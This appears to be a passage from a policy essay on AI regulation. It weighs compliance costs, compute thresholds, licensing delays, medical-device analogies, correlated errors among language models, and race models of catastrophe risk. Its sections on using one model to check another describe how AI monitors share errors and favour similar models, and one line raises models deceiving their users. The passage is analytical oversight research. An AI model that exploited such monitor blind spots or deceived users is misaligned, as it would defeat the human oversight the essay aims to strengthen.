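The last two rows show the effect of firm size. A firm that spreads the €193,000 over ten systems pays €19,300 for each, and its total of about €71,600 per system would lower N + 1 by 16% if every competitor were in the same position. A start-up with one system pays the full €193,000. A large company probably has a quality system already.

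The Center for Data Innovation calculated from these numbers that a company with annual sales of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to put one high-risk system on the market. CEPS objected that many firms already had quality systems, and that its 17% applied only to a firm that met none of the requirements in its ordinary practice. Both points are partly fair, since the higher figure describes a newcomer and the lower one an established software company. The estimates also predate products built on large general-purpose models. Such a product may cost less than €170,000 to develop, which would raise the ratio of compliance costs to development costs.

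If compliance costs kept firms out, buyers would have fewer specialised AI products to choose from, but the number of companies training the underlying models would barely change.

### What happened after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a better-studied case of a rule that raised costs for many kinds of digital firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of available apps to exit and that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

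An app is cheap to build, so the ratio C/D can be high even when the compliance cost is modest. Some of the apps that left were probably abandoned projects whose owners would not do the small amount of work a privacy policy required, and losing them did little harm. The fall in launches is harder to dismiss. Developers cannot always tell in advance which apps will become popular, so when they launch fewer apps, users also lose some that would have succeeded.

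Concentration also rose, at least for a while, in the market for website technology vendors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop smaller vendors, which raised the market's relative concentration by 17%. The shares of vendors owned by Google and Facebook rose most.

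A fixed cost does not fully explain this result, because the vendors did not necessarily close. Websites could also be held responsible for misuse of their visitors' data, and they seem to have preferred vendors they trusted or could not do without. AI rules could have the same effect. A bank that must answer for a high-risk system might buy from a large company that has its documents ready, even if a start-up's system were equally good and compliant.

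By the end of 2018, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had also disappeared, though an effect remained in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The initial response may therefore have been partly caution over a new law. The GDPR also applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, whereas SB 53 reserves most of its duties for a few large developers. This makes the GDPR a closer precedent for the AI Act's high-risk rules than for laws on frontier models.

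### Compute thresholds as exemptions

A compute threshold is attractive as an exemption because a developer can estimate how much computation it will use before training starts, long before anyone can test what the model can do. Training compute also roughly tracks the developer's budget, so the threshold exempts the firms whose compliance costs would be highest relative to their other costs.

A US executive order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above it and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Maldonado, who calls the legal definition technically weak, cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As more models cross the threshold, a rule written for a few companies becomes what she calls a "compliance tax" on ordinary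 ones. SB 53 requires the state to reassess its definitions every year, and the European Commission can change its threshold itself.

Kaplan's statement suggests that the threshold may instead be too high. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that Anthropic's figures already include these stages. Most of the 2026 models would therefore not count as frontier models in California, New York or Illinois, though the EU would still cover any above 10²⁵.

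SB 53 may still cover Anthropic. A company that has trained even one model above the compute threshold, and has enough revenue, is a large frontier developer under the law and must publish a safety framework. A reply to backslashN's post notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded the threshold. But the duty to report on each new model applies only to models above the threshold, so a large developer can release a very capable model below it without that report.

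Lowering the threshold would cover more of the capable models but also more small firms. Anthropic's leaked federal draft sets it at 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. At the prices assumed above, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. If a start-up spent only that and then had to pay $20 million for compliance, N + 1 would fall by more than a third. Real start-ups have other costs, and their compliance might cost less, but the worry is reasonable.

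A revenue floor addresses much of the concern about concentration. Under a test like California's, which combines compute and revenue, a start-up can cross the compute threshold and still avoid the heaviest duties until it earns $500 million a year. At that point, a $20 million compliance bill would take 4% of its revenue, a burden but one unlikely to stop it from growing. The floor weakens safety, however, because a small company can train a dangerous model. When Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it targeted.

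Regulators could instead look at what a model can do. Maldonado wants Congress to direct a federal centre to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it to set common limits on their own progress. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A legal exemption based on loss would also miss the effects of that stage, and a small developer would not know whether it was exempt until it had paid for most of the training.

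### Waiting for a licence

An FDA-style licence would differ from the current laws mainly in making developers wait for a decision. A stent can sell for many years after approval, but a leading AI model may be out of date within a year.

The cost of waiting for review depends on whether competitors wait too. Suppose a model costs $1 billion, would sell evenly over a year, and becomes obsolete on a fixed date because foreign or exempt rivals keep improving. Each day of review is then a day of lost sales. If all competitors face the same review, each new model arrives later but lasts as long as before, and the main loss is the return on the money tied up, here 11.5% a year.

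| Length of review | Fall in N + 1 if rivals do not wait | Fall in N + 1 if all rivals wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4% | 0.4% |
| 141 days (average 510(k)) | 22% | 2% |
| 302 days (average PMA) | 58% | 4% |

Even in the last column, a review longer than about two months costs more than the $20 million compliance team. The middle column is an extreme case, but it would partly apply to any country that licensed models when others did not. Some of that country's developers might release their models elsewhere first, just as device makers used to release first in Europe.

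The table also doesn't distinguish established developers from new ones. An established company can keep selling its previous model during the review, but a newcomer whose only product is under review earns nothing. Licensing could therefore make it harder for a new company to challenge the leaders, even if it barely changed the cost of building a model.

A shortage of evaluators could lengthen the wait, as the shortage of notified bodies did in the first years of the MDR. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators and Illinois's auditors would have to come from a young profession, which could find the largest developers the easiest clients to serve. Licensing evaluators well before the duty begins would reduce the risk of delay. Letting evaluators certify themselves, as in Anthropic's draft, would avoid the queue, but the lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects such auditors to compete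 by offering "the least bothersome audits available". Buyers would then learn little from a developer's compliance, though it would be cheap.

Delay also hurts users. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes this its main objection, citing the years between the European release of beta blockers, a type of heart drug, and their American approval. As with stents, the wait could still be worthwhile if the tests revealed enough, but Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about AI approval suggest that today's AI tests may reveal less than a stent trial does.

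### Would a licence protect incumbents?

Critics of licensing fear that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects an FDA for AI to lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the firms it oversees, and to politically motivated reviews. It cites the White House's response to Anthropic's decision to widen access to Mythos and Fable, which was to impose export controls even though its review process was supposed to be voluntary. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a related complaint that existing state laws require complex and costly administrative processes.

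The ratio of costs, on the other hand, supports those who think the present duties are trivial for the companies that bear them. KPMG notes that only a few companies and models may currently meet the thresholds, though it expects the number to grow. A rule that covers only the largest firms raises their costs but not those of smaller rivals, which if anything favours the rivals. A rule could plausibly entrench the largest firms when it also covers newcomers, imposes a long wait, or depends on officials' discretion, and a full licensing system could do all three.

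Device markets offer some support for the critics, since many more firms entered after the FDA stopped requiring premarket approval (PMA). The comparison is loose, because a PMA accounted for most of the cost of many devices, while an AI licence would probably be a small part of the cost of a leading model. It would fit the makers of cheaper models better, if they needed a licence.

The companies' positions are a poor guide to who would gain, because incumbents can profit from a costly rule that drives out rivals. The companies also disagree with each other, as when Anthropic split from Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts evaluation proposal. Anthropic's federal draft would make it hard for the government to block a release. Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from the executive branch, which is a different motive from keeping out competitors.

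## Are few AI developers safer than many?

If compliance costs drove some AI developers out of the market, the effect on safety would depend on how much the remaining ones differed. A second supplier protects people from a flaw in the first only if it does not have the same flaw. *Safety-relevant diversity* means having several developers whose designs, methods and judgements are independent enough that one error does not affect all of them. Two device failures show that the number of firms is a poor measure of this diversity.

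### Three makers with the same weakness

A duodenoscope is a flexible, lighted tube that doctors pass through the mouth to treat the pancreas and bile ducts. Doctors use one in more than 500,000 US procedures a year, and Olympus, Fujifilm and Pentax made those sold in the country. In autumn 2013 the CDC told the FDA that drug-resistant bacteria might be passing between patients on these devices. According to the FDA's *Infections Associated with Reprocessed Duodenoscopes*, infections occurred even where staff had followed the makers' cleaning instructions. The tube has many small working parts, and all three companies sold models with a fixed end cap that made cleaning harder.

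Hospitals could not avoid the problem by changing supplier, and the FDA could not easily ban the devices because patients needed the procedure. In October 2015 the FDA ordered all three makers to measure contamination in ordinary use, and in March 2018 it sent all three warning letters for supplying too little data. The makers withdrew the fixed-cap models in 2019. By then they had begun trying different designs, such as Pentax's disposable cap, and hospitals could compare these with the older type. Tests found dangerous organisms on 4–6% of samples from the older type and 1.1% from a newer Fujifilm model.

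### A rival with a sound product and too few machines

In 2021 Philips recalled ventilators and CPAP machines, which keep a sleeper's airway open with a stream of air, because foam inside them could break down and enter the airway. The recall grew to 5.5 million devices, and about a year and a half later the FDA had received 90,000 reports of problems, 260 of which mentioned deaths, according to Medical Design Sourcing. As with other such reports, nobody had established that the device caused the problem in each case.

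Philips and ResMed dominated the CPAP market, a sleep doctor told Medical Xpress (2021). The recall did not cover ResMed's machines, but ResMed could not supply both its own customers and Philips's, its chief executive said, according to MedTech Dive. Fierce Biotech's *ResMed looks to fill CPAP gap from Philips' recall* reports that ResMed had to ration its output. Some patients waited up to 12 weeks. Philips was still effectively out of the market after 18 months.

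A worldwide chip shortage caused part of the gap, and a lack of suppliers probably caused another part. An advocate of emergency authorisation, quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, said that dozens of manufacturers sold in Europe and Asia but stayed out of the United States because of barriers to entry. CPAP machines take the 510(k) route, so those barriers did not include a costly PMA.

If one of two equal firms stops selling, the other has to double its output to cover the loss. With ten equal firms, each of the remaining nine has to produce only 11% more. AI companies can copy a model for almost nothing, but they need chips to run it for customers, so customers who suddenly had to switch developers could face the same kind of shortage.

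### What diversity buys

Suppose three makers have equal shares of a market, and each has a 10% chance of a serious flaw that harms all its users.

| Makers with the flaw | Users harmed | Probability if designs are independent | Probability if all share a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 72.9% | 90% |
| One | A third | 24.3% | 0% |
| Two | Two thirds | 2.7% | 0% |
| All three | All | 0.1% | 10% |

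With a shared design, all three fail together a hundred times as often. The expected share of users harmed is 10% either way, so diversity does not make the average product safer, but it lets users switch and gives doctors and regulators something to compare a bad product with. If people discover a flaw a quarter of the way through a product's life and switch at once to a sound one, independent designs cut the expected harm from 10% to about 2.6%. With a shared design, it stays at 10% until somebody changes the design.

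The table also contains an argument against having many makers. With independent designs, the chance that *at least one* maker has the flaw is 27.1%, compared with 10% for a shared design. This hardly matters for duodenoscopes, because a flawed one mostly harms the patients treated with it. But some of the worst harms people fear from AI would reach people who never used the model, for example if it helped someone make a biological weapon. One flawed developer would be enough to cause such harm. For three independent developers to pose no more risk of this kind than a single developer with a 10% chance of failure, each would have to reduce its own chance to about 3.5%.

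Having many developers therefore helps most with errors that affect only a product's users and that somebody notices in time, but each additional developer is also another possible source of harms that spread to everyone.

### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

AI models from different companies look more like the duodenoscopes than like independent designs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on 14,042 four-choice questions, the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Among 349 models on a harder test, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed.

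Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with another method in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its group. After adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, the more accurate models' mistakes were still more alike.

Newer models from different companies still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

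Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation helps little, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.8. The formula describes how much information the judges' average carries and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

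Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, compared with 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure has a wide statistical range, from 3.0% to 8.1%, and may include errors in the answer key, which would look the same as shared failures. Still, on those 17 problems a user could have consulted all 21 providers without getting an answer marked correct.

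Voting among models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. People's errors seem to overlap less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

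However, some evidence suggests that two strong models can have different weaknesses on some kinds of work. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses strayed on 62 tasks, which is a small sample. The scores of Claude and Gemini were almost uncorrelated, at 0.12, while the weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90.

Question difficulty seems to explain little of the correlation between the leading models' errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the errors of weaker models as a measure, the correlation barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. A more serious limit is that most of these tests use questions with known answers. They show that different developers' models share errors of knowledge and reasoning, but only suggest that the models would also share other faults,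 such as a tendency to deceive their users.

### Using one model to check another

Developers and their customers increasingly use one model to check another's work, and this depends on the two failing at different times. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how often both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

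The first model accepts a false claim with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first is wrong 10% of the time.

| Checker's error rate | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, respectively. They tested 15 openly available models from five families on five sets of claims, and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Switching families lowered the correlation but hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted, which was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second way of reading the verdicts, the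 share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of checker matters a great deal. In the table, halving the checker's error rate helps more than changing its family.

A model also tends to give higher marks to models like itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others, and every judge favored models that made similar mistakes, even after controlling for accuracy. A developer that relies on a model similar to its own to approve its work would therefore get an overly favorable result.

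There are better ways to check for shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without an answer key. This method caught between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the data, and missed those where both models were consistently wrong.

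Another option is to combine different kinds of checkers. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, openly available models. A panel that mixed both was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the leading models alone. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok, because the small models made many errors. Human reviewers may be the better source of independent judgement where the stakes justify the cost.

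### Many firms on a few models

Counting the firms that sell AI products overstates diversity further, because many of them adapt another company's model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports that these firms usually supply their own data for further training, while the altered model stays on the original developer's computers. Developers also adapt openly available models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among two million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. One IBM model had 146 descendants, and models in the same family resembled each other significantly.

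*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats each stage of building an AI system as a separate market and converts a concentration index into the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. On the HHI scale, that number is 10,000 divided by the index. For example, 27 equal-sized makers of medical software might include 20 that build on one company's model, five on another's and two on a third's. The software market would look very open, with an HHI of about 370, but the HHI for the underlying models would be about 5,900, equivalent to 1.7 equal-sized firms. An error in the most popular model could reach 20 of the 27 products.

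Outsiders cannot always see links between models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between the two. A regulator that wanted to measure how diverse models are would have to ask developers which models and data they had started from, and then test whether the models make different errors.

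### The case for few developers

Supervision is easier with fewer companies. An agency with 60 qualified evaluators could assign 20 to each of three developers, but only two to each of thirty. Qualified people are scarce, as the EU found when the MDR required its notified bodies to qualify again.

The duodenoscope case suggests that having few companies to oversee may help regulators less than expected. The FDA had only three makers to deal with, yet 29 months after ordering the studies it still lacked adequate data from any of them. The companies were hard to replace, so threats to remove their products carried less weight.

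A second argument is that each developer hurries more when it has more competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

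Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

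In the model, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises when skill matters more in deciding who wins the race (a higher μ), because teams then gain little by skimping on precautions.

The result changes with what the teams know. The next table applies the model's formulas with e at 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
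|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Going from two teams to five usually raises the probability of disaster, sometimes by a lot. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two.

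The model by Armstrong and colleagues makes strong assumptions: there is one winner, only the winner can cause a disaster, any added safety slows a team down, and teams choose only once. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that a static race leaves out whether rivals can observe each other and coordinate over time. Including this could reverse the result on information. In the model, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, but real companies that can see each other's progress may be able to hold each other to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a joint slowdown is harder to sustain when rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities only after a long lag, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead.

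*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyzes the race over time, with each lab deciding how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership, but a catastrophe would destroy every lab's stake, so each lab bears only part of the risk it creates.

| Who sets the pace | Months to reach AI better than top human experts | Probability of catastrophe |
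|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from another group's scenario and fitted the model to them. The comparison between the rows is more useful, though it also depends on how strong the contest is assumed to be. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a rule that binds all three lowers it by 69. If being first mattered half as much, the risk with three labs would be 49%, about the same as with two. Even if the racing argument is right, reducing the number of developers is a weak way to lower the risk from racing.

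A voluntary agreement may not prevent a dangerous race either. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much as before from going faster. In the same model, forcing every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, five times the baseline, lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the labs use some of the added safety to race harder.

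Competition does not always lead firms to neglect safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that drug makers compete intensely and under time pressure but seldom race to the bottom on safety, citing approval requirements, liability and insurers' preferences as reasons. AI developers face much weaker versions of all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. It also finds limited evidence on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

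### The case for many developers

The clearest benefit of having several developers is that their products can be compared. A hospital can notice that one company's software misses more strokes only if it has another company's results for comparison. Shared errors weaken this benefit but don't remove it. Leading models are wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be, but they still disagree on many of their errors, and each disagreement gives a person a reason to check the result.

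Separate research teams may also find different solutions. The three duodenoscope makers developed new designs at different times, so patients did not have to wait for all three. In AI, Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when the two models had made different mistakes before the training. But companies that copy each other's methods would provide little of this variety.

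This creates a conflict between ending the race and keeping models different from one another. In Gan's model, the race ends if every lab publishes its findings at once, because no lab can then get ahead, and the labs slow to the pace set by the common rule. But labs working from the same findings would probably build more similar models. Publishing only safety findings might keep models more varied, though it would do less to end the race.

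The number of developers also affects the regulator's power. If a government depends on one company's model for its hospitals or its defences, it cannot credibly threaten to withdraw that model. The FDA faced a mild form of this problem with duodenoscopes, and patients faced it with CPAP machines when the only large alternative ran short. It is also easier for a few companies to agree on what to ask of officials. With only a few licensees, a government could write strict conditions into each licence, which works as long as it can do without at least one of them.

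These arguments support having more than one supplier for important uses. They do not show that ten frontier developers would be safer than four, and for harms that reach everyone, the arithmetic suggests that four would be safer.

### Device practices that cost little to enter

Some of the FDA's tools add knowledge or pressure without requiring a small firm to pay for a large trial first.

Published standards are the cheapest option. Companies can read them for free, and guidance appeared to speed approval in Stern's data on heart devices. After the duodenoscope infections, the FDA listed the design features that make a device easier to clean and, with two other organisations, published a common method for sampling the devices. A public test for AI models could also let small developers check their work and buyers compare products. But if everyone tests for the same things, they may all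 miss the same flaws, so regulators would need to change the tests and keep some private.

Grading duties by risk also protects small firms, since makers of low-risk products do little paperwork. The device classes suggest that the grading should depend on a product's use. This works much better for firms that adapt models to a particular job than for the developer of the underlying model, which does not know all its uses.

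Postmarket reporting delays part of the compliance cost until the firm has sales. The duodenoscope studies found contamination that nobody had measured before approval, and led to better designs. Reports from outsiders also mattered, because the disease control agency was the first to raise the alarm. An AI regulator could collect reports from customers and researchers as well as developers. It could also ask how many people use each model, because the FDA's reports have been hard to interpret without knowing how many people use each device.

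Rogers proposed insurance for small device makers. It could also suit small AI developers, since premiums would probably vary with sales and safety record. But insurers need records of past losses to judge a developer's safety, and AI developers lack the decades of records that device makers have built up.

### Where the comparison with devices fails

A duodenoscope has one use, so the FDA could define a failure, contamination after cleaning, and measure how often it happened. People use a general-purpose AI model to write code, get medical advice and plan holidays, and a model that is safe for one of these uses may be dangerous for another. A regulator therefore could not judge the model's safety from a single trial result.

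AI also changes too fast for safety studies to take as long as they do for medical devices. Nearly seven years passed between the FDA's order for duodenoscope studies and the final results for Fujifilm's newer duodenoscope. An AI developer may replace a leading model within a year. Reports about an old model would still be useful if the new one shares its faults, but they would come too late to inform the decision to release it.

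The greatest difference between medical devices and AI is the possible size of the harm. Lawsuits do little to deter small device makers, which can lose no more than they own, and the same could be true of even the largest AI companies. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million. Insurance would not close the gap, because an insurer could not pay $10 trillion either. Reports filed after the event would come too late to prevent the damage. For harms this large, regulators would have to rely on checks before release, even though such checks are the rules most likely to have a high fixed cost.
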